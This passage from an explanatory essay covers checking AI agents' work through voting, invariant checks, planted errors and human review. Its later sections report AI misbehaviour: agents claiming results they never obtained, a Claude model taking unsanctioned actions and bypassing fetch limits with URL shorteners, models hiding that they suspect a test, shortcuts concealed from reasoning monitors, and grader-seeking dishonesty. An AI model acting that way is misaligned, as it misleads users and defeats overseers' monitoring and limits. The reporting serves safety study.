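Voting makes failure more likely on some inputs. If 60 percent of programs fail on an input, a majority of three will fail on it about 65 percent of the time, and with enough programs the majority will almost always be wrong. However, the formula describes an average over all possible pairs. A particular pair might fail on completely different inputs and so do better than independence predicts. This is a good reason to measure the correlation for the checkers a company plans to use.

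### How often language models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, using thousands of multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent.

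Random choice is a weak baseline for agreement, since some wrong answers are more plausible than others. But a plausible wrong answer is also the kind that would fool a second checker. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Replacing both an agent and its checker with more accurate models should reduce errors, but the remaining errors may therefore be harder for the checker to catch.

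Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers to grade the others. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the grading model, because a wrong answer counted as correct whenever the grading model had made the same mistake.

A panel of judges has the same weakness. Researchers often express a panel's size as an effective number of votes, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models had an average correlation of 0.39, which made them equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, although less than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would provide only about 2.6 effective votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) likewise concludes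 that adding judges can't increase the independent evidence indefinitely if their errors remain positively correlated.

*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labels for online shops, used a panel of 21 judges that was worth only about 2.6 independent votes. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. The panel still did better than any of its members. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), however, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote didn't always select it.

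These studies mostly concern questions with fixed answers. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) used a task closer to reviewing an agent's work. They asked 28 models to approve or reject factual claims, solutions to math problems, programs, and answers to trick questions, and collected 174,384 votes.

Li and Hai found that a majority of three votes from the same model was hardly better than one vote. They modeled each vote as a hidden score falling on one side of a cutoff, and estimated the "latent" correlation between these scores. The median correlation was 1.00 between repeated votes by one model, and the average was about 0.6 between freely downloadable models from different families.

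A latent correlation of 0.6 is less serious than the 0.6 in the opening example, because the votes are less correlated than the hidden scores. Two checkers that each miss 10 percent of errors would both miss about 3.9 percent of them, which is still nearly four times the rate if their misses were independent. Under Li and Hai's formula, if each committee member is right 80 percent of the time and the latent correlation is 0.6, the error rate of a majority vote levels off at about 14 percent as the committee grows.

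If a wrong refund costs much more than a short delay, a company could require every reviewer to approve the refund instead of using a majority vote. When Li and Hai chose the number of approvals according to how much worse one kind of mistake was than the other, average losses fell by about 13 percent compared with majority voting. When they also accounted for the correlations, the reduction was about 16 percent. Both figures come from new items in the same four tasks, so the right number of approvals for refunds might be quite different.

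*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) found that varying one model's instructions in the hope of getting independent votes did not help on competition mathematics. Different voters got instructions to use different strategies, such as starting with small cases or working backwards.

### Programs written by models

Models can write a program many times at little cost, which has revived interest in N-version programming. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with coding agents in place of students, using the original specification and 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then tested on a million random cases.

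Two or more programs failed together in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected under independence. Most of the faulty programs contained the same geometrical mistake, which appeared in programs from different agents and in different languages. The programs had to check whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size, and many calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. If the points lie almost in a line, the circle through all three is enormous, but a circle just wide enough to reach the two outer points would contain them all.

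Ron and colleagues then tried every possible group of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote, which they consider strong evidence for the method. But one program failed 10,469 times, which accounts for more than half of the 387, and the other 47 programs averaged only 173 failures. Voting was good at overruling that one program. It couldn't correct the common mistake if two of the three programs had made it, and the worst groups still failed 419 times.

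A broader test gave similar results. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models solve 224 programming problems in five languages. The researchers discarded programs that failed three basic tests and compared the rest on about 30 tests per problem. In 66 percent of pairs, the two programs failed the same ordinary tests significantly more often than expected by chance. For tests with unusual inputs, such as the largest allowed value, the share was 72 percent.

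On average, 88 percent of single programs were completely correct, and a majority vote of five raised this to 91 percent. That was 44 percent of the improvement possible if the programs had failed independently. When the same model wrote all five programs, voting achieved only 24 percent of the possible improvement. Changing the programming language made a small difference, and changing the prompt made almost none.

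Nogueira and colleagues left out problems that nearly every model solved or nearly every model failed, so these percentages may not apply to everyday programming. The comparison between kinds of variety is more useful. A company that wants a second program to check the first is better off getting it from a different model, since asking the same model to think differently achieves little.

### A million steps without an error

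Voting with a single model can work extremely well on the right task. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. A model that made each move correctly 99 percent of the time would, on average, make its first error after about 100 moves.

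Their system, MAKER, treats every move as a separate task:

1. A model receives the rules, a strategy for solving the puzzle, the current position and the previous move.
2. It proposes the next move and the position that would result.
3. The system asks again, in a fresh session each time, until one proposal has k more votes than any other.
4. The winning proposal becomes the starting position for the next step.

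The chance that the correct proposal wins is easy to derive if it has only one rival. Suppose each vote is correct with probability p and goes to the rival with probability q = 1 − p. The correct proposal wins once it leads by k votes. If the rival has w votes at that point, the probability of that sequence of votes is p^(w+k) × q^w. Swapping the correct and wrong votes gives a sequence in which the rival wins, with probability p^w × q^(w+k).

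The first probability is (p/q)^k times the second. This ratio doesn't depend on w, and every sequence in which the correct proposal wins has a mirror image in which it loses. The correct proposal is therefore (p/q)^k times as likely to win overall, which makes its chance of winning:

p^k / (p^k + q^k) = 1 / (1 + (q/p)^k)

If p = 0.99, then q/p = 1/99, and each additional vote in the required lead makes an error about 99 times less likely. The correct proposal has to win at all 1,048,575 steps to finish the puzzle, so the chance of finishing is the chance of winning one step raised to the power of 1,048,575.

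| Required lead (k) | Chance of a wrong move at one step | Chance of finishing without an error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | Practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34 percent |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99 percent |

With a lead of three votes, the system would make about one mistake on average over the whole puzzle, so it would finish without a mistake only about a third of the time. Increasing the lead to four adds about one vote per step and makes success very likely.

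Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model. Its error rate on this task was well below 1 percent, so a lead of three votes was enough, and the system made every move correctly.

The calculation assumes that the votes are independent, which seems to conflict with Li and Hai's finding that repeated votes by one model are nearly identical. The results probably differ because the kinds of error differ. Li and Hai asked for judgments, and a model that believes a false claim will tend to approve it every time. In the puzzle, the model already had the strategy and only had to apply it, so most errors were occasional slips. When Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 steps, it never made an error on the same step both times.

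Even so, the errors in the full run were not completely independent. The first two votes were both wrong on more steps than chance would explain. Meyerson and colleagues found that very long or badly formatted answers were more likely to be wrong, and discarding them removed many of these double errors. One step still needed 18 rounds of voting.

The correct answer also has to be more likely than its rival at every step. If the model is right only 40 percent of the time at some step, requiring a lead of three votes reduces its chance of getting that step right to 23 percent. One such step in a million would barely change the average accuracy, but it would probably ruin the whole run. Eckhardt and Lee identified the same danger in inputs on which most programs fail.

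Finally, someone has to divide the task into small steps with answers that the system can compare. The puzzle is ideal for this because each step has one correct move, and the current position contains all the information needed to find it. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary program could also solve the puzzle, but they chose it to test reliability over many steps. The experiment doesn't show that voting would work for a task such as resolving a customer's complaint, where a model has to decide what the steps are.

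### What a second run of an agent would catch

Duplication can catch a slip that an agent makes on some runs but not others, such as promising a refund without calling the refund tool. If a company ran the agent three times on the same request, the runs would probably differ, and someone could investigate. The company would have to compare the proposed actions and carry out only one, so that it didn't issue three refunds.

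Running the agent several times would not have helped the customer who ordered a water filter. Every run would have received the same empty order history, and most would probably have suggested the best-selling filter. A different model might have too. If they had all agreed, the wrong order would have looked safer than it was.

A second checker is therefore most useful if it has different information. A program that reads the billing database can also make mistakes, such as looking up the wrong invoice, but they are less likely to coincide with the agent's.

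If the company's second checker has to be another model, it should choose the one that catches the most errors the first checker misses. Measuring this requires a set of past cases with known errors. The second checker in the opening example caught 90 percent of all errors but only 36 percent of those the first had missed. A model that caught only 70 percent of all errors but 60 percent of those the first had missed would be a better choice, because the pair would then miss 4 percent of errors instead of 6.4 percent.

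## Experiments on consistency checks and planted errors

A second checker can get different information by sending the same data source another query. Suppose an agent queries a laboratory's catalog for the number of samples that passed quality control and came from a tumor, and the catalog returns 240. Without knowing the right answer, a program can also query how many samples passed and did not come from a tumor, and how many passed in all. The first two counts must add up to the third. If the catalog returns 240 all three times, the counts don't add up, and the catalog probably ignored the condition about tumors.

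This check tests an invariant, so it needs no reference answer but also can't supply the right count. A checksum would not have caught the error, because the catalog calculated the wrong number and then sent it unchanged.

The check assumes that every sample either meets the condition or doesn't. If ten of the samples that passed have no recorded type, a working catalog could return 90 tumor samples, 140 others and 240 in all, and the check would raise a false alarm. The same could happen if someone added samples between the queries.

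### Silent faults in real interfaces

Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, built this check into a system called SilentGuard. They first tested 15 public research APIs (interfaces that let one program request data from another) by sending requests with plausible mistakes. Eleven returned a normal-looking result and no error for at least one mistake.

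Ten APIs ignored a filter with the wrong name and returned the count for an unfiltered search. ChEMBL, a chemistry database, returned 2,921,148 instead of 4,225, which is 691 times the correct count. iNaturalist, a site for recording wildlife, returned 18,185, which few people would question, instead of 11,212. Three APIs ignored a filter if its value contained a typo, and six returned fewer records than requested. The researchers chose the mistakes, so these results don't show how often agents make them.

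### Why warnings did little

Dip and colleagues measured the effect on agents with a benchmark built around a catalog of 400 records. Agents had to count the records that met two or three conditions while the catalog had one of six planted faults. The table gives the average for seven freely downloadable models.

| Protection | Wrong answers under planted faults |
|---|---|
| None | 74.0% |
| Judge without the extra counts, advice only | 71.7% |
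| Judge without the extra counts, software blocks suspect answers | 70.8% |
| Judge with the extra counts, advice only | 71.2% |
| Judge with the extra counts, software blocks suspect answers | 6.1% |
| Warning from the check | 70.1% |
| Warning, plus permission to answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% |
| SilentGuard | 1.7% |

The judge was a language model that was given the task, the request and the response. Without the extra counts, it had almost no basis for detecting a wrong count, which looks just like a right one. Advani found a different weakness in judges of false success, which treated confident language as evidence of success.

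With the extra counts, the judge flagged 82.4 percent of the runs with faults and 13.9 percent of the runs without faults. But the agents reported the suspect number in 77.4 percent of the runs it flagged. Permission to give no answer helped a lot on average, though the share of wrong answers still ranged from zero to 59 percent depending on the model.

SilentGuard takes the decision away from the agent. The harness, the program that runs the agent's tool calls, does the following:

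1. After each count, it sends two extra queries for every condition in the request.
2. If the numbers don't add up, it sends the original request again and repeats the check.
3. If the second attempt also fails, it removes the count from the response before the agent sees it.
4. It rejects any final answer that isn't a count that passed the check. After two rejections, it answers that the count cannot be determined.

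Removing the failed count matters. When the harness accepted only counts that had passed the check but left the failed count visible, 8.8 percent of answers were wrong. Agents often tried new queries until one passed, then reported that count even though it answered a different question.

Three more capable models from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 series also needed the harness. In runs with faults, SilentGuard reduced their wrong answers from 70.2 to 0.5 percent. Telling them to run the check themselves instead reduced wrong answers to 4.5 percent, but their accuracy on tasks without faults fell from 92.1 to 20.4 percent. In Rodrigues and colleagues' experiment on mechanical parts, blocking unchecked claims likewise worked better than measurements alone.

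### What it costs to give no answer

SilentGuard avoids wrong answers mostly by not answering. Dip and colleagues combined their results from runs with and without faults to estimate performance if a quarter of tasks had a fault. They estimated that SilentGuard would answer 67 percent of tasks and get 3.3 percent of those answers wrong, while an unprotected agent would answer 90 percent and get 24.6 percent of those wrong.

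Out of 100 tasks, that is about 65 right answers, two wrong and 33 unanswered, compared with 68 right, 22 wrong and ten unanswered. The user loses three right answers but avoids 20 wrong ones, which is worthwhile for most purposes, though someone still has to deal with the 33 unanswered requests.

The trade-off was worse when agents had to list the matching records instead of counting them. On faults that the researchers wrote after finishing the method, SilentGuard cut wrong lists from 37.8 to 11.5 percent, but it also cut correct lists from 56.7 to 7.1 percent. At those rates, withholding lists is worthwhile only if a wrong list does at least 1.9 times as much harm as a correct one does good.

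All these figures come from the researchers' own benchmarks. They also tested agents on nine real APIs, with instructions that gave one filter the wrong name. SilentGuard cut wrong answers from 89.8 to 21.3 percent and raised correct ones from 3.5 to 69.5 percent. However, the extra counts contributed little here. A simpler check, which rejected any filter name missing from the API's published list, did just as well on its own. It also showed the agent what was wrong in time to correct the request. A company should probably start with that check, since it needs no extra queries.

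### Errors that satisfy the invariant

Suppose a catalog search for "batch_1" also matches "batch_10" and "batch_11". Out of 400 records, it might report 130 that match and 270 that don't. The 130 is too high, but a check that the two counts sum to 400 would still pass. Dip and colleagues also built an API that adjusted its answers to keep the sums consistent, and the check caught at most 2.8 percent of its wrong counts.

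In a test run without a model, covering six new kinds of fault and 216 counts, SilentGuard released 53 wrong counts, compared with 132 when there was no check. All 53 came from faults that kept the sums consistent. A version that tried to repair suspect counts released 102 wrong ones and marked 49 of its wrong repairs as verified, which is arguably worse than having no check.

The agent can also send the API the wrong query. The researchers replayed the final queries behind 60 wrong answers that SilentGuard had let through on real APIs. Checking the sums would have caught only eight. In 14 others the agent had dropped one of the two conditions, and in 38 it had written a different query whose results were consistent with each other. The invariant tests whether the API did what the agent asked, so it catches few errors that occur because the agent misunderstood the user.

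### Checks that test nothing

A check may never raise an alarm because the system is healthy or because the check isn't working. The 67 empty checks in Wu's assistant passed because the program that ran them looked for their code under the wrong label and found nothing to run.

Wu found them by deliberately planting faults. Anyone who adds a check has to cause the problem it is meant to catch, confirm that the check reports it, and then undo the damage. One new check kept passing while the thing it guarded was broken, and Wu found the 67 while looking for the reason. Planting faults also revealed checks that searched the code for a certain phrase and found it in their own text.

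Later, Wu staged 16 breakdowns, ten of them copies of past incidents and six aimed at suspected blind spots. Wu added more checks in response to the first round, and the expanded set caught all 16. This result shows only that Wu closed the gaps the exercise found.

Engineers have long tested hardware and software in the same way, as Kraishan notes in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), and some companies now cause controlled failures in live services. Liu and colleagues planted errors in processor operations to test Orthrus, and Altenbernd and colleagues flipped bits during model training. Hardware is easier to test this way than agents are, because a stored number has a fixed set of bits that an experimenter can flip one by one, while nobody can list every way an agent might get a refund wrong.

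### Planting errors in tool results

Several studies in 2026 planted errors in the information that tools return to agents. Kraishan gave six models 24 tasks in simulated settings, such as travel booking and stock trading, and introduced one fault per run. The fault was either an explicit error, such as a timeout, or a plausible wrong value, such as a number that was 20 to 60 percent off or a list with one item missing.

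Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3 percent of runs with an explicit error and 58.8 percent of runs with a wrong value, but they also did so in 26.8 percent of runs in which the tool had worked correctly. The 58.8 percent figure therefore overstates how often they noticed the wrong value. If they would have reported a problem in 26.8 percent of those runs whatever value they received, they noticed the wrong value in only about 44 percent of the rest.

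Kraishan also told two Claude models to check after each call whether the result was what they expected. The models detected 59.6 percent of the wrong values with this instruction and 60.6 percent without it.

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) examined what agents told the user after a planted fault. In 6 to 26 percent of runs, the agent confidently reported a result it had never obtained. This happened most with faults that returned partial data (up to 38 percent of the time), while agents tended to admit failure when the tool refused outright. *AgentCheck* (2026), which changes one tool response and holds the others constant, likewise found that the five agent setups it tested handled bad data worse than crashes.

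A count of agents fooled by a planted error can combine two different problems, checking too late and ignoring what the check shows. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline task in which the tool reports that it has changed a reservation but leaves it unchanged. The agent could discover this by looking up the reservation. One agent might tell the customer about the change and look only afterward, while another might look first, see the old flight and still announce the change.

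In 44 of the benchmark's runs, the agent relied on a planted error and saw evidence against it at some point. In 27 of these, the agent first used the false information before it saw the evidence. A company could deal with those cases by making the harness look up the reservation before the agent replies. In the other 17, the agent had already seen the evidence, so the harness would also have to block the false message.

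### Reviewers who rarely see an error

Companies also ask people to review agents' work, most of which is correct. Psychologists have studied a similar problem by asking people to search images for rare targets. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only 1 percent of the images did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports this result and lists later experiments that found the same effect with road hazards, baggage X-rays and mammograms.

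Experts also miss more targets when the targets are rare. In a study described in *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, specialists missed 30 percent of cancers during ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare, but only 12 percent of the same cancers in a set where it was common. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analyzed millions of searches and found an even sharper drop in detection for extremely rare items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players looking for illegal items spotted 92 percent of those that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time.

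Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined results from 29 publications. They found that when targets are rare, people want more evidence before they report one, but don't consistently become worse at telling targets from other objects. The increase in the evidence they wanted was larger when they learned after every image whether they had been right, perhaps because nearly all of this feedback confirmed that no target was there. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so publication bias may have exaggerated the average.

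It is uncertain how far this applies to reviewing agents' work. Comparing a transcript with a billing record is quite different from searching an X-ray, and reviewers of agent work seldom get immediate feedback, which might weaken the effect. If Wolfe's figures applied, a reviewer who caught 93 percent of errors in a training set where half the tasks were wrong might catch only 70 percent in live work where 1 percent were wrong. In 1,000 live tasks, she would miss three of the ten errors, whereas at her training rate she would miss fewer than one. Improving the agent would still reduce the number of missed errors, because she would miss far more if half the live tasks were wrong.

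The effect is hard to remove. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including slowing people down and having them work in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and these also increased false alarms.

Airports already use planted targets to test their baggage screeners. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, describe a system that adds a picture of a gun or explosive to the X-ray of a real bag. A screener who spots it learns immediately that it was a test, and screeners whose monthly scores fall too low must take more training.

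Becker and colleagues tested whether planted targets also help people find real ones. Students looked for a T among Ls, and 10 percent of the displays contained a T. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that contained a T and pointed out each one afterward, the students found more of the real Ts, with no increase in false alarms. In a second experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. When all the planted targets were Ts, the students got better at finding Ts but not Os.

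This suggests that planting missing refunds in a review queue would help reviewers notice real ones, but might not help them notice refunds sent to the wrong person. A second reader may be as good a use of the money. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found, according to its title, that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan.

Planted errors also help measure how many real errors reviewers miss. Suppose a company plants 40 errors and its reviewers catch 28, or 70 percent. If they also find 14 real errors in the same batch, it probably contained about 20 (14/0.7), so about six remain. The company has to remove the 12 planted errors the reviewers missed before any reach a customer.

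### Estimating the errors nobody found

Two reviewers can make a similar estimate without planting errors. The method is called capture-recapture because biologists use it to estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some and counting how many of those turn up in a second catch.

Suppose two people independently review the same tasks. The first finds 40 errors, the second finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 20 of the first reviewer's 40, so she seems to catch about half of all errors. If her 30 are half of the total, there are 60 errors. Together the reviewers found 50 different errors (40 + 30 − 20), so about ten remain undetected.

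The estimate depends heavily on the overlap. If only 15 errors had been on both lists, the estimated total would have been 80, with 25 unfound. The estimate also assumes that the errors one reviewer finds are no easier for the other to find than the rest, which is rarely true.

In a hypothetical case with 200 errors, half are easy to catch and half are hard. Each of two reviewers has an 80 percent chance of catching an easy error and a 10 percent chance of catching a hard one. On average, each finds 90 errors, and 65 are on both lists (64 easy and one hard). The formula estimates a total of about 125 (90 × 90/65). The reviewers have found 115 between them, so they would conclude that about ten remain, when 85 do. The estimate is too low because their large overlap on easy errors makes both reviewers look more thorough than they are.

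Eckhardt and Lee described the same problem for separately written programs, and it also affects the earlier estimate of missed processor defects at Meta. The estimate leaves out errors that neither reviewer could detect, such as those hidden by a false entry in a record both trust. The estimate can also be too high if the reviewers specialize. If one looks mainly at amounts and the other at company policy, their lists will overlap less than chance would predict, even if they have found nearly everything between them.

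### Do planted errors resemble natural ones?

Planted errors can favor the wrong remedy if they behave differently from natural ones. Dip and colleagues tried sending every request twice and using the second response. In tests on another team's benchmark where each planted fault affected only the first call to a tool, this raised the success rate from 39.9 to 60.4 percent. SilentGuard reached only 47.6 percent, which the researchers had not expected. But on the real APIs, which ignored the misnamed filter every time, sending requests twice left 89.5 percent of answers wrong, almost the same as doing nothing. On the benchmark, it also repeated actions such as bookings and payments more than twice per run. A company that tested its agent only with temporary faults could therefore choose a remedy that pays some bills twice and still gives wrong counts.

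Kraishan's faults were temporary too, since each occurred once per run. Only one of the faults Dip and colleagues planted, the ignored filter, closely matches a failure they measured in real APIs. They modeled the others on plausible bugs, and nobody knows how common those are.

Most of these experiments also put the error in what the agent receives, but the missing refund was the agent's own mistake. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) comes closer to the refund case by planting a wrong but valid-looking value in the agent's request and comparing the run with a clean run of the same task. To test human reviewers, a company could take a transcript of a successful refund, delete the refund call and the ledger entry, and keep the confident closing message.

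The most realistic planted errors would be copies of the company's own past mistakes with the names and amounts changed. But those mistakes were probably easier to notice than the ones still hidden, so reviewers would catch a larger share of the planted errors than of the real ones. Checking a random sample of finished tasks against the billing database would reveal some of the mistakes reviewers missed, and the company could plant copies of those next.

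## How agents differ from faulty chips and dormant defects

A company can check a sample of an agent's refunds against its billing database, which records whether each one went through. It has no comparable record to check a contract summary against. This is one of several ways agents differ from a processor that returns a wrong sum or a radiation machine with a bug that appears only under certain conditions. Some of these differences are smaller than they look, and a few make agents easier to inspect.

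### When many answers are acceptable

A processor that gives the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³ as 0 is wrong, whatever the user wanted. But if the owner of a bakery asks an agent to summarize the 30-page lease on her shop, several different summaries could be good. One might begin with the rent and another with the repairs she has to pay for. A third might leave out the repairs because she already knows about them.

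Duplication is a weaker check for agents than for chips. Orthrus can treat any difference between two cores' outputs as an error, but two runs of an agent will nearly always produce differently worded summaries, so a difference between them is weak evidence of an error.

Some parts of the task do have right answers, such as the lease's annual rent, end date and notice period. The agent's supplier could make it enter these in a short form next to the summary, with the clause number for each. A program could then check that each clause contains what was entered, and compare the forms from two runs even if the summaries differ.

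The form would miss errors in whatever it leaves out. Suppose the lease lets the baker leave after three years, but only if she has always paid the rent on time. A summary that omits the condition would pass the check on the figure, and she might rely on a right she has already lost. The supplier could have a lawyer read a sample of summaries and sort the errors by whether the form would have caught them. If it would have caught 28 of 40 errors, catching the other 12 would require a human reader or a better form.

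A form can also distort the work if developers use it to train the agent. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right end of the level, so the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. An agent trained on the lease form might similarly fill in every field correctly and neglect the rest of the lease.

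### The same weakness in every copy

Once Facebook's engineers had traced the missing files to core 59, they could take that machine out of service and keep using the others. If one copy of a language model tends to report refunds it hasn't made, replacing it with another copy won't help, because every copy has the same weights. A design flaw shared by every chip of one type would be a closer comparison than a single bad core.

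Removing a weakness from the model itself is difficult. Developers have tried "unlearning" methods, which train a model to lose particular knowledge, such as how to carry out cyberattacks. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that most of the methods it tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A habit such as claiming unfinished work may not behave like knowledge, but developers who train it away should consider that it may only be dormant.

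However, many errors have causes outside the model that engineers can isolate. EconoTimes' *Misleading Advice Drives 46.7% Relative Decline in Gemini 3.1 Pro Test Score* (2026) describes an experiment at Google DeepMind with Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. When the researchers added plausible but wrong advice to the tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro's pass rate fell from 67.4 to 36.0 percent. Warning the model to watch for bad suggestions recovered only some of the loss. A company whose prompt contained such advice would probably gain more by correcting it than by warning the agent about it.

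It can be hard to tell how much of an agent's failure is due to its environment. The four intrusions that Anthropic found resulted from a configuration mistake in tests built by a single outside partner, so the setup is an obvious possible cause. But Claude Mythos 5 evidently went beyond its task without such a mistake in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, where the internet connection was deliberate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model, running without its usual cyber safeguards, took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs.

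AISI no longer gives models internet access as standard in its cyber tests. This removes the opportunity without changing the model, but it works only if the agent can't get around the restriction. Anthropic found Claude using URL shortening services, which give a web page a second address, to get around limits in its page-fetching tool. A company that wants to cap an agent's payments should therefore put the cap in the payment system, where the agent can't change or bypass it.

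A company that finds a weakness in one copy of a model knows that every copy of that version has it, although the weakness may show only with certain prompts and tools. That gives its investigators an advantage over Facebook's engineers, who had to search the rest of their fleet for the defect they found in core 59.

### Actions that nobody can take back

Engineers can repeat a calculation as often as they like to test a chip, but rerunning an agent's task can repeat its effects. If an agent has paid a plumber's £900 invoice and an auditor reruns the task to check whether the agent handles it correctly, the plumber may be paid twice. A payment system can prevent this by ignoring a second request with the same reference number, but that doesn't recover money sent to the wrong plumber.

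Repeating a task may also fail to reproduce the error. In AISI's test, 34 of the 43 runs contained no unsanctioned action, so one rerun would miss the behavior about 79 percent of the time. Five reruns would all miss it about 31 percent of the time (0.79⁵), and AISI would need 13 for a 95 percent chance of seeing it again. Inconsistency affects even easy questions. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind exam that measures how often models get easy questions right every time. The best model scored 92.4 percent.

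The usual answer to both problems is to replay the task many times in a copy of the environment. For the plumber's invoice, the company could do the following:

1. Restore the accounts to their state before the payment, on a computer with no connection to the bank.
2. Replace the bank with a program that records payment requests without sending money.
3. Give the agent the original request 100 times, restoring the accounts each time.
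4. Count the wrong payments, then change one thing, such as the wording of the prompt, and repeat the process.

Accident investigators can rarely rerun an accident with one condition changed. They could not send the *Herald of Free Enterprise* out again with the same tide and tired crew to see whether an indicator light would have saved it. An agent's developers can test Hopkins's but-for causes directly. Suppose the agent that ordered the wrong water filter makes that mistake in 90 of 100 replays. If it makes the mistake in only 2 of 100 when it receives the customer's order history, the missing history was a but-for cause in most of those 90 runs. If it makes the mistake in 15 of 100 when the history is still missing but the prompt no longer demands a specific recommendation, that demand was usually a but-for cause too.

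The copy has to include whatever caused the error. If the substitute for the bank accepts every payment instantly, it can't reproduce an error caused by a slow reply. Recorded replies from the real bank are useful only while the agent makes the same requests as before, because a new request has no recorded reply.

The agent may also recognize the copy as a test. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a pre-release examination of Claude Opus 4.6 that found cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. If an agent is more careful in tests, a replay will make it look safer than it is. Adding realistic detail to the copy should help, but it is hard to know how much is enough.

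### Training that changes what a model reports

A faulty processor can behave differently during a test, as one of Ma and colleagues' machines did, but detecting the fault doesn't change how the processor behaves afterward. Developers do, however, adjust a model based on its scores on their checks. If a check penalizes the signs of a problem, training may remove those signs without fixing the problem.

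Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor it for signs of trouble. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that penalized a model for taking shortcuts, meaning ways to earn a high score without doing the task properly. The penalty was mistakenly applied to the written reasoning as well. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent at the start of training to 36.4 percent by the end.

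*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes more details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while solution features that suggest a shortcut became 26 percent more common. A monitor that counted those words would have shown a large improvement while the behavior got worse. If shortcuts themselves also rose by 26 percent, for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from 11 to 46.

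In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, presumably to whatever applied the penalty, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. However, Google analyzed a small run that was not part of any production model, so the size of the effect could be quite different elsewhere.

Højmark and colleagues studied a broader tendency, in which a model learns to do what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is whatever scores the model's work, such as a program or another model. This tendency is hard to detect because, when the grader rewards what the user wants, a model with the tendency behaves the same way as one that tries to do what the user wants.

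The researchers therefore put the two in conflict. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run and made two copies of each. They trained the first copy on invented articles and textbooks which implied that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way to write a loop in the programming language Python, while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. The second copy's documents implied the reverse. The researchers then measured:

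grader gap = (share of list comprehensions when the grader prefers them) − (share when the leadership prefers them)

For example, if the first copy used list comprehensions 80 percent of the time and the second 30 percent, the gap would be 50 points in the grader's favor. A model that gave both preferences equal weight would have a gap of zero. Using two copies matters because a single copy might write more list comprehensions just from having read about them so often.

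The gap tended to grow during reinforcement learning. When the researchers set other authorities against each other, such as users against OpenAI's leadership, the gaps stayed near zero. They then tested honesty instead of coding style. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish the task. Late in training, the model's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded than it had early in training.

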